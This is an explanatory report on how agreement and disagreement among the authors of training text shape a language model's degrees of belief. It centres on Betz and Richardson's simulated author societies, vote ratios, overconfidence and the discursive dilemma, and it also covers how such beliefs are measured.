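# How Agreement and Disagreement Among Training Authors Shape a Language Model's Beliefs

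## Authors, training text and what a model can be said to believe

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can generate new text from those probabilities. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text its developers train it on. The largest corpora include much of the public internet, so their text comes from very many authors. "Author" here means any source of training text with its own beliefs, whether a person, a newspaper, an institution or another text-generating program. Authors contradict one another about diet, history, politics and sometimes plain fact, and a model that learns from all of them has to assign some probability to each of their answers.

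How the model divides that probability, and whether its answers are then consistent with each other, resembles an older problem in voting theory: how a group should combine its members' judgments. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, studied the two subjects together in an experiment. They simulated societies of authors who each held consistent beliefs about how to rank a set of objects, trained models on the texts those authors produced, and compared the models' beliefs with the authors'. The comparison makes sense only if a model has beliefs and they can be measured, and philosophers and computer scientists dispute both assumptions.

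### What pre-training rewards

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or following text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the opening "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would receive a higher probability next time. In masked-token prediction, the procedure instead hides a token inside a sentence, and the model predicts it from the words on both sides.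 OpenAI's GPT models learn by the first method, and Google's BERT (2018) by the second. Both methods score the model on the probability it gave to the token an author actually wrote.

The usual score is cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand sentences about one painting, identical except for the last word: 600 call it forged and 400 call it genuine. A model gives "forged" the probability *q* and "genuine" the probability 1 − *q*. Its average penalty is

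L(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), which equals zero only at *q* = 0.6, where the penalty is 0.673. The penalty is slightly higher, 0.693, at *q* = 0.5, which favors neither side. It is much higher, 0.984, at *q* = 0.9, which strongly favors the majority, because the small reduction in penalty on the 600 sentences is outweighed by the increase on the other 400. As *q* approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit.

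Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a forecaster paid by it expects to earn the most by announcing the probability they really hold. When such a rule is applied to a corpus, the best score comes from frequency matching, which means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text. Betz and Richardson build on this to predict that a model's confidence in a sentence will follow how often the corpus presents it as true.

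The calculation has no bearing on whether the painting is a forgery. It counts sentences regardless of who wrote them, so one author with 600 sentences counts as much as 600 authors with one each. It also assumes that nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two groups. If the sentences calling the painting forged all came from auction catalogues, a model could lower its penalty by predicting "forged" after catalogue prose and "genuine" elsewhere. Finally, 0.6 is the best possible value, and real training on a large, varied corpus may not reach it.

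### Measuring a degree of belief

A model's degree of belief in a statement is the probability it gives the statement rather than its negation when asked in a specified way. The definition includes the way of asking because different ways can produce different probabilities.

One way to measure a model's degree of belief reuses the training task. An experimenter hides the word "north" in "Berlin lies north of Warsaw" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "north" and "south" in the gap. If "north" receives 0.45 and "south" 0.30, the degree of belief in the original sentence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. Betz and Richardson also elicited beliefs by mask prediction, but they used an artificial language that could express only an ordering of objects, which kept the ambiguities of English out of the measurement.

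Another way is to put a question. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, begin with the probability that "yes" follows "Is it the case that *p*?" and then correct it twice. A model may agree in other words ("indeed", "sure"), so they add up the probabilities of all expressions of assent. It may also decline to answer, which would make its confidence look too low, so they set assent against dissent only:

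cr(*p*) = assent(*p*) / (assent(*p*) + dissent(*p*)).

In practice, they think counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough. The formula measures what they call revealed belief, and it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

The wording of the question can change the result even for a single statement. In an invented example using the Berlin sentence again, a model asked whether Berlin lies north of Warsaw gives "yes" a probability of 0.36 and "no" 0.24, so its degree of belief is 0.60. Asked whether Berlin does *not* lie north of Warsaw, it gives "yes" 0.33 and "no" 0.27, so its degree of belief in the negation is 0.55, which implies only 0.45 for the original statement. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow for this in their definition, and they expect that a sufficiently incoherent corpus could push both a statement and its negation above one half.

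Real models have shown the same sensitivity to wording. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) gave small models pairs of equivalent questions, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?". On that set, the models gave the same answer to both questions in a pair 69.5% of the time. On a second set, built from a database of facts about people, they did so 25.8% of the time. These models had about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the percentages are out of date, but results still need to be reported with the wording of the questions.

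A third approach uses a probe instead of the model's answers. A probe is a small separate program that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence, and estimates from them whether the model represents the sentence as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta, using statements already labelled true or false. On scientific facts absent from the probes' training set, accuracy was 81 to 83%. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), it fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. They also tried probes that need no labels, requiring only that the probabilities given to a statement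 and its negation add up to one. Those probes scored between 50 and 57%, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not".

So the probes had picked up something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including that the probe may track whether people commonly believe the sentence. This possibility complicates the study of disagreement among authors, because where most authors are right, the true sentences are also the ones most authors assert, and testing on those sentences cannot show which property the probe tracks. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 7 and 13 billion parameters by placing other sentences before the statement under test. Sentences with no bearing on the statement's truth often still changed the probe's output. Better probes may well exist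 by now, but probe readings need to be treated with the same caution as a model's stated answers.

### Corpus, representation, voice and default

Talk of "what the model thinks" conflates what its training text says, what the model represents internally, and what it writes in a given voice. For example, the corpus contains many texts that describe the earth as round and far fewer that describe it as flat, and anyone with access could count them. After training, the model represents something about the earth's shape in its activations, possibly including the fact that people disagree about it. The online essay *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, about the model OpenAI released in 2020, considers a case where school science is written in one style and flat-earth rants in another. It predicts that the model will show different apparent beliefs depending on which it is completing. If the model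 continues a rant with flat-earth claims, it has correctly predicted what ranters write, but this is poor evidence that it represents the earth as flat.

The default output is the model's answer to a plain question that suggests no voice. Post-training, the later stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, can change this output a great deal, and so can the rule for choosing words. A model that has learned the 60/40 split about the painting will answer "forged" every time if the software always picks the most probable word, but about 60% of the time if the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities. The degree of belief is the same in both cases, but an observer who only counted answers would think the model was certain in the first.

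### Whether "belief" is the right word

The simplest objection to the word "believe" is that a model is like a library, which can hold two contradictory books without being at fault because it only stores them. On this view, which *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* puts forward, asking what a model believes is a category mistake. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, name the scholarly version bibliotechnism and trace it to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards language models as a cultural technology like the printing press. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues similarly with an encyclopedia. Wikipedia contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but someone who says Wikipedia *knew* this is speaking figuratively. Shanahan holds that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which.

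Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and whether a given model does so is a question for experiment. Lederman and Mahowald object on different grounds. They think bibliotechnism can explain why a new sentence from a model has meaning, since the sentence may inherit its words and grammar from human text. They think bibliotechnism has much more trouble explaining how a model can invent a name for a newly created object and then use it to refer to that object, since no earlier text links the two. Beliefs and intentions would explain this behaviour more simply. That counts as evidence that the model has them under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if and only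 if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept the example without accepting the conclusion.

A model also differs from a library in how it handles disagreement. A library can hold 600 catalogues on one side of a question and 400 on the other without combining their views, but a model trained on them has to combine them because it produces a single set of probabilities for each context. This doesn't show that the model believes anything, since an opinion poll also combines views.

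Hofweber and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They argue that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is head chef of a French restaurant. The standard for the internal states of a purely pre-trained model is instead how well they help predict the corpus. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be there only because it helps prediction, so they do not count it as belief. Training that rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard, although they concede that human raters may reward only what the raters believe to be true. They disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about whether tracking truth merely to aid prediction is enough for belief, a question that no measurement of a model will settle.

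What an inconsistent model has done wrong depends on its aim. Coherence can mean logical coherence, which requires that a set of beliefs not contradict itself, or probabilistic coherence, which requires (among other things) that the degrees of belief in a statement and its negation add up to one. Hofweber and colleagues hold that neither requirement applies to a model whose only task is to reproduce an incoherent corpus. For a model that aims at truth, they borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a set of beliefs is scored by its squared distance from the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. The invented model above, with 0.60 for the Berlin sentence and 0.55 for its negation, scores 0.463 if the sentence is true and 0.563 if it is false. Moving to 0.525 and 0.475 lowers these scores to 0.451 and 0.551. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases,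 so a model that aims at truth has no reason to keep the incoherent one.

Other researchers set aside the definition of belief and test for its usual marks. Hase and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "maximally bland" sense of the word, in which even a raccoon has beliefs if attributing them helps to predict what it does. They tested whether models' judgments were consistent under paraphrase and whether they respected entailment. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "A viper has a brain". Models that judged the first kind of statement correctly also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. A model that gets the consequence wrong should also reject the premise, but the models did so in only 16.5% of cases. They seem to have learned many true sentences without much of the logic connecting them. Hase and colleagues conclude that such models have belief-like qualities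 to a limited extent, and they keep using the word "belief" because belief comes in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for internal representations also come in degrees. The criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model must draw on the representation when it produces its output.

The rest of this report uses "believes" in the bland sense. A model believes a statement if its degree of belief, under a stated way of asking, is above one half. This does not imply that the model understands the statement or is sincere, and it allows a model to have beliefs that contradict one another.

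## How a model pools the judgments of its authors

The forged painting example contains a single disagreement. Real authors disagree about many questions, and two people who differ on one may agree on many others. Inter-author diversity is the extent to which authors' beliefs differ across the questions they write about. A model trained on a diverse corpus has to assign a probability to each of those questions, and that probability can depend on what the authors believe, how many of them there are, and how much each one writes.

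The number of authors in a corpus is easy to confuse with the diversity of their judgments. Twenty-five newspapers that copy every election result from one news agency have no diversity on election results, whereas two historians can disagree about nearly everything. The volume of text is also separate, since a prolific author can fill most of a corpus with one opinion. Variety of style, topic or vocabulary is separate too, because texts in very different styles may give the same date for a battle, while textbooks written in identical prose may give several. In text from the internet, all of these tend to increase together because a larger collection brings in more writers, subjects and opinions. An experiment can vary some of them while holding others constant.

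When beliefs take the form of rankings, Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how far two people agree. It compares the number of pairs of items that both people put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Suppose Ana ranks four films A, B, C, D and Ben ranks them B, A, D, C. They disagree about two of the six pairs, A and B and C and D, and agree about the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Two people who rank at random will on average agree about half the pairs, which gives an average τ of 0. The share of pairs they agree about is (1 + τ)/2.

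For a larger group, one can average tau over every pair of members. This average can't fall far below zero, because if Ben reverses Ana's ranking and Carla reverses Ben's, then Ana and Carla agree completely. Among 25 people the lowest possible average is −0.04, so an average near zero in a group that size means close to the greatest disagreement possible.

### The simulated societies

Betz and Richardson wanted a corpus in which they knew every author's beliefs, so they used simulated authors. Their artificial language has 200 names and two relations, R and S, and each sentence puts one name in one of these relations to another. They suggest thinking of the names as tennis players, of R as "is taller than" and of S as "is shorter than". Four rules supply the logic:

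- No player is taller than herself.
- If one player is taller than another, the second is not taller than the first.
- If one player is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, the first is taller than the third.
- "2 is taller than 9" and "9 is shorter than 2" mean the same thing.

A set of sentences is consistent exactly when some ranking of the players by height makes every sentence in the set true. A complete ranking of 200 players determines which player is taller in each of the 19,900 pairs.

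Each author ranks some or all of the players and believes everything that follows from the ranking. One author in the article ranks nine players, from tallest to shortest, as 2, 4, 10, 1, 7, 8, 9, 6, 5. She believes that 2 is taller than 1 and that 9 is shorter than 1, and therefore that 2 is taller than 9. She leaves out player 3 and has no opinion about him. Her texts contain only sentences she believes, and every belief she can express is equally likely to appear. The sentences often form short arguments, such as the two premises about players 1, 2 and 9 followed by their conclusion. All authors use the same bare language, so differences of style can't affect the outcome.

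The authors in a society may share background beliefs, which take the form of a common ranking of some of the players. Betz and Richardson varied the number of authors (5, 15 or 25), the share of the 200 players that the common ranking covered (none, a quarter, half or three quarters), and the authors' reach (50 or unlimited). An author can write down a comparison of two players only if they are no further apart in her ranking than her reach, so an author with a reach of 50 can express less than half of what she believes. Betz and Richardson created five societies for each of the 24 combinations of settings, or 120 in total. Each society produced 101,000 texts, divided equally among its authors, so an author wrote about 20,200 texts in a society of five and about 4,040 in a society of 25.

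They then trained one model on each society's corpus. All 120 models used T5, a Google design that takes a text with gaps and writes the missing parts. Every model started from random parameters, so its beliefs about the players could only come from its own society. In half of the training exercises, the model filled in hidden parts of a text, and in the other half it continued a text. Training stopped after 18 passes over the data, or sooner if the model's score on 1,000 reserved texts stopped improving.

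The experimenters measured beliefs on random samples of 1,000 sentences by masking the relation between the two names in each sentence and having the model predict it. No text came before the sentence, so nothing indicated which author the model was completing. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), a follow-up using the same artificial language, also measured beliefs after other sentences, which gives the model's degree of belief conditional on that earlier text. The 2022 figures, which were measured without earlier text, are closer to a pooled view.

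### How much the authors disagreed

Betz and Richardson also computed Kendall's tau for each society. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.22, with a median of 0.055. They labelled societies above the median "high agreement" and those below it "high diversity". Taken at face value, a tau of 0.22 means that even in the society with the most agreement, authors agreed on only 61% of pairs.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the design. In a quarter of the societies, the common ranking covered 150 of the 200 players, so every author ordered the same 11,175 pairs identically, or 56% of all pairs. If the authors agreed on only half of the remaining pairs, as they would by chance, tau would be about 0.56. Even a common ranking of 100 players should bring tau to about 0.25, above the reported maximum. The article's main text does not explain how tau treats players whom only some authors rank, which complicates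 the calculation. But counting the affected pairs as neither agreement nor disagreement would not explain the discrepancy, because the 11,175 shared pairs alone contribute 0.56.

The absolute values are therefore unreliable, so "high agreement" is best read as higher agreement than in the other half of the societies. Authors in the high-agreement half may have agreed about most things, or they may still have disagreed widely.

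### The vote ratio

To compare a model with its society, the experimenters needed a single number for what the society as a whole thinks of a sentence. They used the vote ratio, the share of authors who assert the sentence, with an author who is silent on it counted as one half:

VR(*s*) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of authors and *v*ᵢ is 1 if author *i* holds and can express *s*, 0 if she holds and can express its negation, and 0.5 otherwise. Silence covers two different situations. An author may have no opinion about a pair of players, or she may have one that her reach prevents her from writing.

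Suppose five authors consider whether player 2 is taller than player 9. Three assert it, one denies it and one is silent. The vote ratio is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/5, or 0.7. This ratio preserves the margin, whereas a majority vote would return only "yes". Statisticians call such an average a linear opinion pool.

The vote ratio is close to the share of training text on each side, but the two differ when some authors are silent. Of the four authors who spoke in the example, three were in favor, a share of 0.75. The difference grows as more authors are silent. If one author asserts a sentence and four are silent, the vote ratio is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6. A model that matched frequencies would give the sentence a probability of 1, because every mention of the pair in the corpus is on the same side.

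### How closely the models followed the vote

Betz and Richardson compared a model's degrees of belief with the vote ratios by mean squared deviation, the average of the squared differences between them. If a model gives 0.9 to a sentence with a vote ratio of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.04. Betz and Richardson sorted the sentences by the share of authors who spoke about them. The averages below are for societies with unlimited reach.

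| Share of authors who speak | 5 authors | 15 authors | 25 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.117 | too few cases |
| Up to one third | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.055 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| More than two thirds | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The pattern was the same with a reach of 50, and the last row ranged from 0.010 to 0.017. So when most authors spoke, the deviation was between 0.010 and 0.024 in every kind of society, or a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points. It rose to between 0.117 and 0.197 when nobody spoke, a typical gap of 34 to 44 points. The experimenters conclude that models form beliefs roughly in accordance with vote ratios, especially when few authors withhold their judgment.

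The first row covers comparisons that no author wrote about, so their vote ratio is 0.5 by definition. The deviation of 0.179 means that the models were typically confident about these sentences anyway, giving them a probability of around 0.9 or 0.1. Some of this confidence may come from combining different authors' statements, a possibility that matters more when reach is limited.

The second row partly tests whether the models followed authors or text. In a society of five, it covers exactly the sentences about which a single author spoke, because two authors out of five are more than a third. The vote ratio of that author's claim is 0.6, while frequency matching would put it at 1. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would therefore differ from the vote ratio by 0.4 every time, for a mean squared deviation of 0.16. The models' actual mean squared deviations were 0.106 with unlimited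 reach and 0.162 with limited reach. These are about what one would expect from models that learned what the corpus contained and were unaffected by how many authors had kept quiet, though they are not proof, because an average of squares doesn't show the direction of the errors.

The low figures in the last row are also less impressive for large societies than they look. When 25 authors rank two players independently, the vote usually divides almost evenly, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have a mean squared deviation of only about 0.01 on such pairs. Predicting a vote of 11 to 14 when it was actually 14 to 11 gives a squared deviation of just 0.014. On a pair from the common ranking, the vote ratio is 1 or 0, so always answering 0.5 would give a squared deviation of 0.25. Because the averages mix both kinds of pair, they are good evidence that the models learned what all of their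 authors agreed on, but much weaker evidence that a model with 25 authors could predict which side had won a close vote.

### Over-confident and under-confident models

A model can take the same side as its authors on every question and still be more or less decided than they are. Betz and Richardson measure how decided a set of beliefs is by its informativeness, the average of (1 − 2*x*)² over all the degrees of belief *x*. A degree of belief of 0.5 contributes 0 to this average, 0.6 contributes 0.04, 0.9 contributes 0.64, and certainty either way contributes 1. They call a model over-confident if its informativeness is higher than that of its society's vote ratios, and under-confident if it is lower. The players' heights are fictional, so neither term implies that the model's beliefs are right or wrong.

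Most of the models were over-confident. The exceptions were models trained on many strongly disagreeing authors, which were under-confident.

The number of authors matters here in a way that is separate from their diversity. If every author ranks every player, the informativeness of the vote ratios follows directly from the society's average tau:

informativeness = (1 + (*n* − 1)τ) / *n*.

To see why, we can score each author +1 or −1 on a pair of players according to which one she ranks higher. The average score on that pair is 2VR − 1, and its square is the pair's informativeness. Expanding the square gives a term for each author paired with herself, which is always 1, and a term for each author paired with every other author, which averages τ. With independent authors, whose τ is about zero, the formula gives an informativeness of 0.2 for a society of five and 0.04 for a society of 25.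 At a τ of 0.055, it gives 0.24 and 0.09. Adding authors who disagree to the same extent therefore pulls the vote ratios toward one half.

A model trained on 25 independent authors has little room to be under-confident. To fall below 0.04, its degrees of belief must typically lie within ten percentage points of one half. These models plausibly learned that opinion was divided without learning the small margins by which one side led. This would also explain why they could have a low mean squared deviation but follow close votes poorly.

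Part of the over-confidence in the other models may come from how silent authors are counted in the vote ratio. When one author speaks and four are silent, the vote ratio is 0.6, which has an informativeness of 0.04, while the frequency-matching answer is 1, which has an informativeness of 1. A model that reproduced the corpus exactly would therefore count as over-confident. The random samples included sentences whether or not authors could write about them, so the comparison includes such cases, but their effect on the overall result is unknown.

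*Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary for general readers by the research group DebateLab@KIT, describes a model's initial views as "hearsay" that simply mirrors its training data. This fairly describes where the views come from, but it is less accurate about their strength, because some models were under-confident and models also held firm views on pairs that no author had compared.

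### Counting authors and counting texts

Betz and Richardson summarize their main result as "one author, one vote", although they introduce the hypothesis by supposing that each *text* has one vote. The two are equivalent in their societies because every author wrote the same number of texts, but they differ in most real corpora, where authors write different numbers of texts.

Suppose one author writes 1,000 texts in a corpus and nine others write 100 each. Every text mentions a certain claim once, which the prolific author asserts and the other nine deny. The claim then has the support of 1 in 10 authors (0.10) but 1,000 of 1,900 texts (0.53). A model that gave each author equal weight would firmly reject the claim, while one that gave each text equal weight would narrowly believe it.

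Both methods average the authors' judgments, but the first weights authors equally and the second weights them by how much they write. The scoring rule used in pre-training favors the second because, as with the forged painting, the score doesn't depend on who wrote what. The rule counts mentions of a claim rather than texts, so a text that repeats a claim three times counts three times. An author's influence on a question therefore depends on how often she writes about that question. If the prolific author mentioned the claim in only one text out of ten, her side would have 100 mentions against 900, and its share would fall back to 0.10.

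Even in the simulated societies, authors with equal numbers of texts did not necessarily mention a given comparison equally often. An author who ranks 100 players has 4,950 comparisons to write about, and an author who ranks all 200 has 19,900. If both have unlimited reach and write equally long texts, the first repeats each of her comparisons about four times as often. The models' beliefs might therefore match shares of mentions better than vote ratios, and the figures for sentences with a single speaker suggest this. A cleaner test would give one author half of the 101,000 texts, keep everything else the same, and check which of the two averages the model's beliefs match.

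If models weight authors by how much text they produce, an institution that publishes every document it writes would have more influence than one that publishes only a yearly report, and a program that generates text in large volumes could have more influence than either. An author whose text many websites copy would also gain influence, unless the developers remove the copies before training.

### Frequency in natural language

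Earlier work that Betz and Richardson review also connects a model's beliefs with how often claims appear. Kassner and colleagues (2020) trained a model on an artificial corpus of logically related facts. They found that its beliefs came mainly from memorization and little from reasoning, and depended strongly on how often each fact occurred. Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared the predictions of pre-trained natural-language models with how often people report things. The predictions matched well for common judgments but were systematically biased for rare ones.

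The two halves of that second result correspond to two roles of frequency. Relative frequency sets the target, which is the same whether the mentions divide 6 to 4 or 600 to 400. Absolute frequency affects how close the model gets to that target, because training can adjust the model's parameters at each mention. Betz and Richardson suggest a similar explanation for the closest fits in their experiment, which came from societies with limited reach. Authors in those societies made fewer different statements, so they repeated each one about twice as often.

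Natural language complicates both roles. Every claim in the artificial language has exactly two wordings, but an English claim can be worded in any number of ways. Differently worded mentions can add up only if the model treats them as the same claim, and the small models that Hase and colleagues tested often gave different answers to equivalent questions. People also choose what to write about. A simulated author is equally likely to express any of the beliefs she can write down, but local news outlets report that a road is closed far more often than that it is open. A model that matched the frequency of such reports would overestimate how often roads are closed, even if every report was true and no two authors disagreed.

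For these reasons, it remains a hypothesis that the findings from the simulated societies apply to commercial language models. The DebateLab summary presents the experiments as confirming that large language models get their first judgments by aggregating the texts they were trained on. Betz and Richardson are more careful in the 2022 article, where they write that their study only suggests explanations. They think that showing the same mechanism operates in natural language would require systematic tests of models of different designs and sizes, together with their training data.

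## Why consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

Every author in the simulated societies held consistent beliefs, and the models learned roughly how those authors were divided. A model trained this way can still be inconsistent because it learns each sentence's share of the training text. It is much like a group that votes on connected questions one at a time, which can contradict itself even when none of its members does.

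### The discursive dilemma

The usual illustration is a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both conditions and finds him liable. Another thinks his conduct would have broken a contract but that no valid contract existed. The third thinks the contract was valid but that he kept to it. So two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that he broke it, and two find him not liable. Each judge is consistent, but the three majority verdicts contradict one another.

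The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986. The general name for them is the discursive dilemma, which occurs when majority votes taken statement by statement yield an inconsistent set although every voter is consistent. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that it has the same logical structure as a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet's paradox concerns rankings, so it carries over directly to the tennis players. Suppose three authors rank players A, B and C by height, tallest first:

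| | A taller than B | B taller than C | C taller than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 (A, B, C) | yes | yes | no |
| Author 2 (B, C, A) | no | yes | yes |
| Author 3 (C, A, B) | yes | no | yes |
| Share in favor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the authors write equally often about each pair, a model that matches frequencies gives each of the three sentences a probability of 2/3. It then believes, in the bland sense, that A is taller than B, B is taller than C and C is taller than A, which cannot all be true.

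The dilemma needs at least three connected statements. A set of statements is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true but removing any one makes the rest consistent. The two statements in a set of two cannot both have majority support, because two majorities of the same voters overlap and a voter in the overlap would contradict herself. In a set of three, each voter can consistently accept two statements, so each statement can have the support of two thirds of the voters. In a set of ten, each can have 90% support. Betz and Richardson cite the result that statement-by-statement majority voting can produce an inconsistent set if and only if the judgments cover a minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements. They designed their artificial language to contain minimally inconsistent sets of exactly three statements.

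Grandi gives a matching test for the rules that connect a set of yes-or-no questions. If every voter follows the rules, the majority's answers will too, provided the rules are equivalent to a list of conditions that each mention at most two of the questions. "If A is taller than B, then B is not taller than A" passes this test. Transitivity fails because it connects three questions, with two comparisons implying a third.

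Adding authors does not necessarily remove the problem. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) studied how likely a contradiction like the court's is when many people vote on some premises and on a conclusion that follows from them. In their model, people's underlying views may be related in any way, but each person's vote also varies independently. They prove that, under mild assumptions, as the number of voters *n* grows, the worst-case probability of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays roughly constant. If average opinion gives a clear and consistent set of majorities, extra voters make a contradiction less likely. But if a large population is split evenly among the three judges' lines of reasoning, extra voters make a contradiction more likely.

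### How often the models contradicted themselves

A model has degrees of belief where a court has yes-or-no verdicts, so Betz and Richardson needed a measure of inconsistency for degrees. They took three sentences that cannot all be true and put the degrees of belief in them in order, *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ *x*₃. The two sentences with the higher values together imply that the remaining one is false. In fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be true to a degree, a conjunction can have the value of its weaker part, here *x*₂. Since the conjunction and the remaining sentence exclude each other, their values should add up to no more than 1:

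*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 ≤ 0.

This is the transitivity constraint. A model that violates it does so by *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. For example, values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 satisfy the constraint because the lowest two add up to 0.9, while 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 violate it by 0.2. The three-author example violates it by 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or one third.

A model can violate the constraint without producing a discursive dilemma. With values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, it violates the constraint by 0.1, but its yes-or-no beliefs are consistent because it disbelieves one of the three sentences. A count of violations will therefore be higher than a count of outright contradictions.

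The models violated widely varying shares of the constraints, some as many as one in five. That is a high rate, since a model whose three degrees of belief were unrelated random numbers, spread evenly around one half, would violate one in four. Half of those violations would occur when all three were above one half, which would happen an eighth of the time. The other half would occur when only one was below one half, but by less than either of the others was above it, which would also happen an eighth of the time.

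An exact record of the authors' votes would be more consistent than that. If authors rank all the players independently and at random, each ranking agrees with either one or two of the three sentences. The vote ratios violate the constraint only if, for each sentence, more authors reject that sentence alone than accept that sentence alone. With very many authors, this is as likely as getting three heads in a row, so the rate is one in eight. With five authors, it is about 4%. The rate can be higher if some authors are silent, since the three votes then come from partly different people, or if the model makes mistakes in learning the votes. A rate of one in five probably requires silent authors, learning mistakes, or both.

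Betz and Richardson found a correlation of *r* = 0.54 between each model's violation rate and the rate in its society's vote ratios. Models also tended to be more incoherent when their authors disagreed more or had limited reach. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models were inconsistent because they pooled the authors' judgments sentence by sentence. One reason they give for this conclusion is the lack of an alternative explanation.

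The correlation supports a link, but squaring it gives 0.29, so about 70% of the variation between models is unexplained. The article's conclusion also notes that diversity makes it harder for a model to memorize facts consistently, which suggests another explanation. Diverse societies would have more contradictory votes and also produce models that learned those votes badly, so the two violation rates would rise together even if the models' contradictions were mostly learning errors. A more direct test would check whether a model violates the constraint on the same triples of players as its society's votes do, as it should if voting is the cause.

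### The objection from probability

The more basic objection is that the pooled view in the three-author example is coherent, so there is no incoherence to explain by voting. If someone picks one of the three authors at random, the chance that she considers A taller than B is 2/3, and the same is true of the other two sentences. At least one of the sentences must be true and at most two can be, so coherent probabilities for them must add up to at least 1 and at most 2, and here they add up to exactly 2.

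The same holds for any society of authors with complete, consistent rankings. Averaging their judgments gives the probability of getting a particular answer from a randomly chosen author, and such probabilities are always coherent. Even the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which Betz and Richardson use to illustrate a violation, add up to 2 and would be the correct probabilities if half the authors rejected only the first sentence, 30% only the second and 20% only the third.

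A lottery with three tickets and one winner has the same structure. It is reasonable to be two-thirds confident that any given ticket will lose, although they cannot all lose. A contradiction appears only when someone turns each degree of confidence into a plain belief. In the model's case, it appears when an observer counts every probability above one half as a belief, or when the fuzzy constraint is stricter than the probability limit. Fuzzy logic does not require this stricter limit. Another of its standard rules for "and" gives *p* and *q* together the value *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative. If the three sentences combined by this rule must have a value of zero, the constraint becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 2, the same limit that probability theory gives.

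The pooled view is therefore incoherent only by some standards, but people who use the model can still get contradictory answers. If the model in the example always gives the most probable answer, it will contradict itself whenever someone asks all three questions separately. If it instead picks each answer at random in proportion to its probability, it will contradict itself a third of the time. It could avoid this within a single conversation by taking its earlier answers into account. Once it has written that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, only Author 1's views fit the text, and she thinks A is taller than C.

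The defense also applies only to an exact average that gives every author the same weight on every question. Training text may not weight authors this way. If one group of authors writes only about A and B, another only about B and C, and another only about C and A, the text may be unanimous on each comparison but circular overall. Frequency matching then gives three probabilities of 1, which add up to 3. Limited reach can have the same effect.

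Most of the models were also over-confident. If a model exaggerated each majority in the example from 2/3 to 0.8, its probabilities would add up to 2.4, which no mixture of consistent authors could produce. Exaggerating every majority in the same way would change how much a model violates the fuzzy constraints but not how many it violates, so we can't tell from the violation rate how many models exceeded the probabilistic limit.

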